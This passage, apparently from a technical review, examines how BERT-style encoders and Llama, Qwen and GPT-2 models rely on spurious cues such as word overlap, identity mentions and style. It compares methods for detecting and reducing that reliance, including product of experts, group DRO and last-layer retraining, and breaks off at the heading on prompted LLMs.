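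The next stage tests whether a trained classifier uses the pattern. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second LLM checks that the label still holds. For an original text x and its edited version x′, the effect is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

where y is the label that the pattern goes with. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for y falls by more than 0.03 on average and the fall is statistically significant. The confirmed patterns can then define groups for the training methods described below.

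On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including three kinds of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and hypothesis length. BERT-base relied on nine of them and RoBERTa-base on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it.

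The edits can also separate spurious words from real evidence, which correlations alone can't do. If an edit removes "awful" but keeps the review negative, other negative words must remain, so a classifier that judges the sentiment should hardly change its answer. In two sets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 word patterns that correlated with the label and were common enough to test.

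The study also covered CivilComments, a dataset of 450,000 comments on online articles, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as "male" or "Muslim" (*WILDS*, 2020). A classifier can learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. The search had no access to the identity labels but recovered six of the eight identities, all except "male" and "female". It also found other patterns, such as frequent use of "you".

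The method can't find most style cues, because style and topic are hard to express as a true-or-false check. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed which label was correct. Six such edits could lower the average probability by up to six points, twice the threshold, so effects only slightly above the threshold are doubtful. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o usually removes them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each one.

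### Do other datasets reveal cue reliance?

An easier check is to test a model on other existing datasets for the same task and treat a low score as a warning. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works for question answering, where a model must find the answer in a passage. The paper compares popular models trained for this task on one dataset, SQuAD.

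The team measured reliance on five known cues, such as an answer's closeness to words from the question. For each cue, they split SQuAD's validation set into questions that can be answered using the cue and questions that can't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and by their scores on each of five other datasets. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

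| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with the ranking by cue reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation set | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A τ of 0.81 means the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, while 0.09 means about 55%, hardly better than chance. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were therefore much less informative than SQuAD, though the comparison somewhat favours SQuAD because the team also measured cue reliance on SQuAD's validation set. Even with a high-τ dataset, a developer can choose the wrong model. Choosing the top scorer on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean 23% more average cue reliance.

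Different datasets can also share cues. When Štefánik's team trained RoBERTa-large on SQuAD, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.2% on SQuAD questions where a cue failed, compared with 15.3% when they trained it on TriviaQA. Although TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting reliance on cues, it was one of the worst for preventing it, so a developer can't assume that a good test set is also good training data.

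### What each training method requires

Methods for reducing reliance differ in how much a developer must know beforehand.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Product of experts | the cue, or a weak model that is likely to rely on it |
| Reweighting with a bias-only model | the cue, or a weak model that is likely to rely on it |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | the cue, and a group label for every training example |
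| Retraining the last layer | the cue, and group labels for a small held-out set |
| Counterfactually edited data | neither, but people must edit examples |
| Smoothing overconfident labels | neither |

### The product of experts

This method begins with a bias-only model, a simple classifier that sees only the cue. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave it features such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. They trained this model first and kept it fixed while training BERT. The loss then depended on a combination of BERT's probabilities p and the bias-only model's probabilities b:

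p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

For each label, this method multiplies the two probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At test time, BERT makes its predictions alone.

Suppose that out of every ten training pairs with full word overlap, eight are entailments, one is neutral and one is a contradiction. The bias-only model learns these proportions. Partway through training, BERT might give such a pair the probabilities in the second row.

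| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model (b) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BERT (p) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Combination (p̂) | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each entailment pushes BERT's score for entailment up in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of entailment. Each of the other pairs pushes it down in proportion to that probability. In ordinary training, which uses p, the ten pairs give

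8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = +2.0

so BERT leans further towards entailment. With the combined probabilities, they give

8 × 0.077 − 2 × 0.923 = −1.2

and BERT leans back. The pushes cancel out when BERT gives each label a probability of one third, because the combination then matches the true proportions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. BERT can't reduce the loss any further by using overlap, so it has to use other evidence, such as word order.

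*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) presents the same method, developed at about the same time. It describes the method as training the main model on what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. The main model learns nothing from an example if the bias-only model is certain of the right answer, and learns as usual if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

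The formula assumes that, among examples with the same label, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by planting a cue whose reliability depended on another token. They used an older network instead of BERT. When that token showed that the cue was random, the network gave the label indicated by the cue a probability of only 22.5%, when it should have been about 33%. It had learned to cancel out the bias-only model and so leaned away from the cue. Their remedy was to have the network learn a weight g(x) for how much to trust the bias-only model on each text:

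p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

This raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8% in the planted test, but it helped BERT less than the basic product did on HANS.

### Reweighting

A bias-only model can also be used to weight training examples. Clark and colleagues weighted each example by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. In the example above, each entailment would get a weight of 0.2 and each of the other pairs 0.9. The eight entailments would then total 1.6 and the two other pairs 1.8, so the two groups would count almost equally.

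| Training of BERT-base | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Product with learned weight g(x) | 84.3% | 64.0% |

Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs on HANS, so the gap of just over a point between reweighting and the product of experts means little. Reweighting has a clearer disadvantage when the bias-only model gets no training examples badly wrong. In another test of the older network with a planted cue, a token nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so the examples received nearly equal weights. Reweighting reached 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product of experts.

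Removing the examples that a bias-only model gets right is a more drastic version of reweighting. The next table gives He and colleagues' results for BERT. The HANS columns show F1 scores for non-entailment.

| Training | MultiNLI accuracy | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Product, overlap and negation features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
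| Product, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Removal, overlap and negation features | 51.7% | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

After removal, BERT went from mostly answering "entailment" on HANS to mostly answering "non-entailment", and its accuracy on MultiNLI collapsed. Its apparently good HANS scores are weak evidence of improvement, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 66.7 in all three columns.

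The hypothesis-only bias model can't detect word overlap, yet it led to the highest score on the overlap examples. Chance differences between runs may explain this, or training on harder examples may help in general, as Rajaee and colleagues found.

A developer who can't name the cue can use a weak network as the bias-only model, assuming it will learn little except cues. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tried this with TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT. They reweighted training examples by (1 − b(y))^γ, where γ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. BERT-base's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap examples rose from 38.9% to 75.3%, averaged over five runs.

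### Optimising for the worst group

The methods so far change how much each example counts according to a bias-only model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs no such model, but requires a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues used their six MultiNLI groups, which are based on label and negation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

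minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes it gradually:

1. Take a training example and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1.
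4. Update the model, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 3 multiplies a group's weight by 1.35, while a loss of 0.01 barely changes it. Groups that the model gets wrong therefore gain influence.

For BERT on MultiNLI, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. But it worked only if training stopped early. When Sagawa's team trained until BERT fitted the training data almost perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% without it. By then every group's training loss was close to zero, so no group's loss stood out, even though BERT still made many errors on new examples from the worst group.

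Tu and colleagues found that longer training improved HANS scores. This is compatible with the previous result, because models learn the counterexamples late in ordinary training, whereas group DRO gives them more weight from the start.

Simply sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training, apparently because BERT fitted the rarest group at the expense of others.

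### Retraining the last layer

If an encoder already represents the right features, changing how the classification layer weighs them might be enough to reduce reliance on a cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned BERT as usual, discarded its classification layer and froze the rest. They trained a new layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group, and penalized large weights to push those on unhelpful features toward zero. They repeated this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

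The table compares this with group DRO and Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. For CivilComments, the 16 groups are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity.

| Method | MultiNLI average | MultiNLI worst group | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
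| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

Retraining one layer came within three points of group DRO on MultiNLI and matched it on CivilComments, with much less computation. It needed group labels only for the held-out examples. Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but its developers used them to choose its settings.

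The patterns found by *UNMASK* can replace these hand-made group labels. Retraining the last layer with groups based on these patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human labels. Groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical checks gave 68.2%.

That advantage depended on the training method. With a product of experts, patterns from the automated search gave 66.0%, while a list of the words most associated with each label gave 69.3%. The automated patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned an identity, but less accurate on toxic ones.

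In the same study, retraining the last layer did not work for word overlap. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. The paper's explanation is that a frozen encoder's grammatical information is too spread out for a new layer to reweight. By contrast, a product of experts with extra reweighting raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0%.

RoBERTa started with a much higher score than BERT on HANS, 74.5%, but did worse on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was 55.7%. The pretraining that helped RoBERTa with word overlap evidently did not stop it from relying on the identity cue.

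### Editing examples to break the cue

Another approach is to add counterexamples by editing existing examples. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) did this for about 1,670 SNLI pairs. People revised either the premise or the hypothesis to change the correct label. When they revise only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so its wording alone no longer predicts the label. The editors don't have to identify the cue first.

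| Training data | Original test pairs | Revised test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 64.3% |

With the same amount of training data, including revised pairs raised accuracy on revised pairs by almost 12 points and lowered it on original pairs by about four. Training on the mixed set also gave higher accuracy than training on 60 times as many original pairs on the revised test, but not on the original test. The accuracy of a separate classifier that saw only hypotheses fell from 69% to 44% when it was trained on the mixed data, which supports the claim that the revisions weakened the cues in the hypotheses.

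Part of the gain could still come from the classifier getting used to revised sentences, because the training and test revisions follow the same procedure. People may also introduce new habits when they edit, as they did when they wrote the original hypotheses. LLMs can now do some of this editing. *UNMASK* cites a 2025 method by Jaimes that finds suspicious two-word phrases and has an LLM rewrite premises to change the label.

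### Smoothing overconfident labels

Du and colleagues developed a method that needs neither the cue nor group labels. It uses the cue scores from their experiment on which examples a model learns first. They first train a teacher model in the ordinary way. If the teacher gives label j a probability of t_j and the example's cue score is u, between 0 and 1, the smoothed probability is

s_j = t_j^(1−u) / Σ_k t_k^(1−u)

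For a teacher that is 90% confident of entailment, the formula gives these results:

| Cue score | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A student model of the same size then learns from a mixture of the true labels y and the smoothed probabilities s:

loss = (1 − α) · H(y, p) + α · H(s, p)

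H is the usual classification loss, p is the student's prediction and α is 0.8. Training therefore does little to increase the student's confidence when the evidence for a label looks like a cue.

BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 58.0%, about the same as with a product of experts (58.6%). Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 84.2% to 84.4%, whereas the product of experts lowered it to 82.2%.

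However, the cue scores account for only part of the improvement. When the team assigned the scores to random examples, HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, an increase of more than half the full gain. On the hard part of MultiNLI, made up of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the randomly assigned scores lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 73.7%, while the correctly assigned ones raised it to 77.1%. The scores therefore seem to matter more for cues in the hypothesis than for word overlap.

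The method was also much less effective against a strong planted cue. In the earlier test with the unusual quotation mark, DistilBERT labeled every marked hypothesis an entailment. After smoothing, it classified 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs correctly.

### The cue remains in the encoder

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether models that score better on a challenge set still represent the cue. They trained a probe to tell from BERT's CLS vector whether every hypothesis word also appears in the premise. They used a compression score to measure how easily the probe could extract this information. The score is the number of bits needed to send the answers without the vectors divided by the number needed with them, so a higher score means easier extraction.

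| BERT-base on MultiNLI | Compression | HANS overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Reweighting with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and training against the cue made it easier still. Raising γ, which strengthens the reweighting, also made it easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, the cue tended to be easier to extract from models that improved more on hard examples, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. For the seventh, negation words in MultiNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so its exact size is uncertain.

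One possible explanation is that a model needs to recognise full word overlap to know when to check the word order more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov also point out that accessible information about a cue isn't necessarily harmful. But if a developer trained a new classification layer on biased data, the cue would still be readily available in BERT's vectors, so the new classifier might rely on it.

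### No method resisted every cue

Most of these experiments target one or two cues, but real data may contain many. Zhou and colleagues used their benchmark of planted word, style and concept cues to test three methods designed to resist spurious cues in general. A2R and CR are meant to select the parts of a text that justify the label and base the prediction on those parts, which in A2R are whole sentences. AFR fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the fine-tuned model handles poorly.

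The table gives cue gaps on Yelp reviews with the cues at full strength, measured in macro F1 points.

| Cue | BERT | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 31.0 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 30.9 |
| Country or city | 33.4 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 28.9 |
| Formal or casual | 21.5 | 32.0 | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 36.2 | 21.6 | 31.6 |

A2R almost eliminated the country or city gap, probably because that cue is in its own sentence, which the method can leave out. Style runs through every sentence, so A2R can't remove it this way, and its style gaps on Yelp were larger than BERT's. AFR made little difference to any of the four gaps.

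CR had a smaller gap than BERT for 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and cue, so it looks like the most consistent method, but it scored lower than BERT on the reversed test set for half of the 12. For "honestly" in GoEmotions, CR scored 17.5% on the reversed set and BERT scored 35.3%. CR's gap was still smaller, at 31 points to BERT's 48, because CR also did much worse when the cue was helpful, scoring 48.3% to BERT's 83.4%.

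## Do large language models do better when fine-tuned on the same data?

LLMs usually do better than BERT, but their advantage is large for some cues and close to zero for others. The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained three of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, on the same planted cues as BERT. The smallest has 7 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as BERT-base.

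### Three Llama models beside BERT

The table gives the cue gaps in accuracy, in points, with the cues at full strength.

| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 27.0 | 4.6 | 55.7 | 5.5 |
| Yelp, synonyms | 18.7 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Yelp, country or city | 26.9 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Yelp, Shakespeare or Hemingway | 27.1 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
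| GoEmotions, "honestly" | 71.2 | 48.9 | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| GoEmotions, synonyms | 40.8 | 11.8 | 2.7 | 27.0 |
| GoEmotions, country or city | 57.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GoEmotions, Shakespeare or Hemingway | 55.0 | 44.7 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The Llamas had much smaller gaps than BERT on Yelp, with one exception. On GoEmotions, all three models were barely affected by the sentence naming a country or city, but they lost 35 to 57 points when the author styles switched labels. Formality had a similar effect, with gaps of 43 points for Llama-3-8B, about 48 for Llama-2-13B and 59 for BERT. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model pick up subtle features, including subtle cues.

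With weaker style cues (λ = 0.6), two of the three Llamas had no advantage over BERT on GoEmotions. BERT had a gap of 18.6 points for author style and 12.6 for formality. Llama-2-13B (21.5 and 16.3) and Llama-3-8B (22.8 and 14.6) had larger gaps for both cues. Llama-2-7B still had a much smaller gap than BERT for author style (9.2), but about the same gap for formality (12.4).

The Llama results also varied far more between runs. The reported variances imply that the standard deviation of the author-style gap on GoEmotions was about 8 points for Llama-3-8B and 25 for Llama-2-13B, compared with at most about 4 for BERT. Llama-3-8B's 57.2 is therefore no evidence that it relied on author style more than BERT did, and the ranking of the three Llama models is unreliable.

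The exception on Yelp is Llama-2-13B with "honestly". Its macro F1 fell from 0.723 on the ordinary test set to 0.161 on the reversed one, a much worse result than BERT's. A faulty run or a scoring error seems more likely than extreme reliance on one word. The model also scored only 17.6% on the original, unmodified reviews, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Half the reviews in the ordinary test set lack "honestly" too, so a model that couldn't rate such reviews could hardly have scored 72.7% there. The results table has a division error where the variance should be, which suggests a single run, and at λ = 0.8 the gap between the ordinary and reversed test sets was only 4 points.

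### Differences in training and scoring

Zhou and colleagues gave the models the same texts but trained them differently.

| | BERT | Llamas |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | all | small added matrices (QLoRA) |
| Answer | label from a classification layer | rating in generated text |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0005 on Yelp, 0.002 on the others |
| Passes through the data | 15 or 20 | 4 to 10 |

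QLoRA stores a model's original weights at low precision, freezes them, and trains only small matrices added to them. This restricts changes to the model more than full fine-tuning does, which might leave less room for learning a cue. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. It compares full fine-tuning on CivilComments with LoRA, the same technique without the low precision. With added matrices of five different sizes, the LoRA models stayed close to the fully fine-tuned one in both accuracy and the gap between groups. However, this comparison covers only one dataset and doesn't rule out an effect of the learning rate or the number of passes.

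The way the Llamas answer also affects their macro F1. On the ordinary Yelp test set for "honestly", Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 71.9% but a macro F1 of 0.514. All five ratings are equally common in that set, so the two scores should be close, as they are for BERT (63.4% and 0.625). One possible cause is the scoring program, which takes the first character after an opening bracket as the rating. If a few answers contained digits outside the range from 1 to 5, the program may have counted each such digit as an extra label with an F1 of 0. Two extra labels would lower an average F1 from 0.72 to 0.72 × 5/7 = 0.51.

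The choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. For formality on Yelp, Llama-3-8B's gap is slightly larger than BERT's in macro F1 (25.1 points versus 21.5) but less than half of BERT's in accuracy (8.6 points versus 19.3). Zhou and colleagues base their discussion of the Llamas on macro F1, so they probably overstate the Llamas' weakness on some cues.

### Why a model that fits its data uses the cue

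A bigger model might be expected to see through a spurious cue, but a model that fits its training data perfectly will use the cue. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, express this as a formula for a task with two labels, 1 and 0. Suppose a model's probabilities match the training data exactly and, among texts with the same label, the cue is independent of the content. Then for a text with cue value s,

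log-odds of label 1 = log-odds from the content alone + log( P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) )

The last term is the same for every text with that cue value. If 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones are in slang, the term is log 9 for a slang review, so slang multiplies the odds of "positive" by nine. The next table applies this to a negative review in slang.

| Probability of "negative" from content alone | After adding the cue | Answer |
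|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | wrong |
| 95% | 68% | right |
| 99% | 92% | right |

A model that uses the content better therefore makes fewer mistakes even if it gives the cue the same weight. This could explain part of the Llama models' advantage. It would also fit their poor results with author styles on GoEmotions, where the rewriting may have made the emotions harder to identify.

It can't explain the whole advantage on Yelp. At λ = 1, no one-star training review contains "honestly" and every five-star one does. A model that followed this pattern exactly would get all the one-star and five-star reviews in the reversed set wrong, so it could score at most 60%. Llama-2-7B scored 67.3% and Llama-3-8B 67.0%, while BERT scored 36.4%. Both Llama models must have given the word less weight than the training data justified, perhaps because they had learned in pretraining that "honestly" is compatible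 with any opinion.

The formula also leads to a remedy that needs no retraining. Matton and colleagues use a second model to rewrite each incoming text so that there is one version for each value of the cue, then average the classifier's answers across the versions. In tests on six LLMs and two classification tasks, this often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the cue was balanced, but the developer still has to know what the cue is.

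### BERT against GPT-2 at the same size

The Llamas differ from BERT in their training objective as well as their size, since they learn by predicting the next token. Kasa and colleagues separated the two by comparing BERT with GPT-2, which has about 137 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. They tested three main ways of classifying:

- BERT computes the probability of each label from the CLS vector.
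- A "pure generative" GPT-2 learns from texts with the label placed in front. To classify a text, it computes how probable the whole text is after each label and picks the label with the highest result.
- A "pseudo-generative" GPT-2 learns from texts with the label placed at the end. It reads the text once and predicts the label as the next token.

For a text with tokens x₁ to x_n, the pure generative model chooses the label y with the highest value of

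Σ_j log P(x_j | y, x₁, …, x_{j−1})

Every token contributes to this sum, even if it has nothing to do with the label. Suppose a text has 20 slang words and the model gives each a probability 1.2 times as high after "positive" as after "negative". Together they favour "positive" by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which outweighs a word like "boring" that is ten times as probable after "negative". After the first few slang words, a perfect model would give further slang about the same probability under either label, so the style would count only once, but a real model may not do this.

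The team used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite positive sentences in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. They varied the share of sentences whose style matched their label from 50% to 90%. The purely generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every level. At 90%, its worst-group accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT.

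Kasa and colleagues also report about 90% overall accuracy for both models, which doesn't fit their statement that they assigned styles at random in the test set. Random assignment would produce four groups of similar size, so a model that got one group entirely wrong could score at most about 75%. The 90% probably comes from test data in which style still mostly matched the label.

On CivilComments, where the cues are identity mentions, they also tested a BERT-style model that predicts a masked label token. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The models in the first three columns started from random weights.

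| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, pure generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-style, masked label | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The two models that scored zero had failed to learn the task, so their zeros are not evidence of cue reliance. Both had an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833, exactly the scores of a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic when 88.6% of them are. At the larger sizes, the pure generative GPT-2 was always the worst, but neither BERT nor the pseudo-generative GPT-2 was consistently better than the other. The language experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a few points mean little.

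BERT and GPT-2 also differ in attention and pretraining data, so the team isolated the classification method by building two small networks with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters. Each input was a list of numbers: one determined by the label plus random variation, one spurious number that matched the label 90% of the time, and several of pure noise. The network that predicted the label directly relied mainly on the number determined by the label. The network that modelled the inputs for each label had lower worst-group accuracy, and extra noise lowered that accuracy to near random guessing. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern.

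These results contradict a 2025 paper by Li, Kumar and Pathak, which concluded that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues object that the evidence for that view comes mostly from images. They also criticise the paper's simplest experiment for comparing a method with an exact solution to one that must find its solution step by step.

Zhou and colleagues had the Llamas produce the rating after the review, as the pseudo-generative GPT-2 does, so the failure of the pure generative method has little bearing on them. A pretrained GPT-2 used in this way did about as well as BERT, so predicting the next token doesn't seem to protect a model by itself. The Llamas' advantage on Yelp more likely comes from their size or the amount of pretraining. In 2025, Weller and colleagues released pairs of encoders and next-token models with the same data, architecture and training recipe.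 Repeating the style experiment with those pairs would remove most of the remaining differences between the two kinds of model.

### Newer models with full fine-tuning

Studies from 2026 show that newer LLMs still learn spurious cues when all their weights are trained. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B on CivilComments, MultiNLI, Quora Question Pairs and FEVER without changing the data. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models were less accurate on examples where the cue pointed to the wrong label.

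The researchers also added a marker to the start of every negative film review and no positive one. The smallest Qwen model classified the reviews with about 87% accuracy before fine-tuning, but only about 51% afterward on a test set in which the marker no longer predicted the label. The test reviews still contained all the evidence the model had used before, so fine-tuning had taught it to rely on the marker instead.

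Sun and Troitskii undid some of this damage on the four unaltered datasets. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components ordered by size, and kept only the largest 5% to 20%. This shrank the gap between groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They propose that fine-tuning stores the cue mainly in the smaller components. But removing components also moves the weights back towards the original model, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that.

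Two other small LLMs gave similar results. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted a capitalisation cue in SST-2. With no planted cue, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy was 93.2%. With the cue in 99% of the training data, its accuracy on sentences without the cue fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing between the task's two labels. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

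Singh then used probes to find the direction in each layer's vectors that best predicted the label and the one that best predicted the cue. The more closely the two directions lined up in the later layers, the more accuracy the models lost. Penalising this alignment during training helped with capitalisation and with word overlap in MultiNLI, but did little for a planted speaker name, whose direction was already nearly at right angles to the label's.

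The models in these two studies have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading LLMs. The one experiment here that uses models of up to 70 billion parameters has them write answers instead of choosing labels.

### Cues in post-training

After pretraining, developers post-train an LLM to follow instructions and give good answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on individual answers marked as good or bad.

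The team trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted pattern. In one dataset, for example, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, first for training with 10% of the examples affected and then for training with 90%.

| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
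|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document, correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document, answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
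| Questions about a document, answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The word and date patterns did almost no harm, but this offers limited reassurance. A model can add a date to its answer and still be right, whereas following a misleading cue in a classification task means choosing the wrong label. The tests also didn't reverse the pattern, and every training set contained it to some degree.

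The largest drop came from training the model to reply "no answer". With SFT, the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, further than the smallest model, which fell from 44.2% to 12.2%. However, this pattern is hardly a spurious cue, since a model that learns to decline nearly every question is following most of its training examples.

DPO and KTO look more stable than SFT, possibly because of their training settings. SFT used three passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO used one pass and a rate four to seven times lower. DPO's scores on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the pattern, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the models.

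Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, can also teach a model to follow a cue. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, GPT-2 was rewarded for writing positive text when a prompt had a target feature and negative text when it didn't. A second, irrelevant feature usually accompanied the target. The harder the target feature was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it stopped following the irrelevant one. In three tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest to extract, it needed counterexamples to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

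### Resistance to typing errors is a different property

LLMs can be much less sensitive than encoders to noisy text. *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds of model to find and classify words for events in Bangla news, then tested them on clean text, automatic speech transcripts and text with simulated typing errors. The noise isn't linked to any label, so these tests don't show how the models respond to spurious cues.

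BanglaBERT-large, an encoder, had a macro F1 of 68.9 on clean text and lost an average of 14.6 points on the noisy versions. Llama 3.1 8B had 57.6 on clean text and lost only 2.7. Despite its smaller loss, Llama scored almost the same as BanglaBERT-large on noisy text (54.9 and 54.3). Another encoder, XLM-R-large, lost 11.4 points but still averaged 59.2 on the noisy versions, higher than either.

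## Do prompted large language models avoid these cues?

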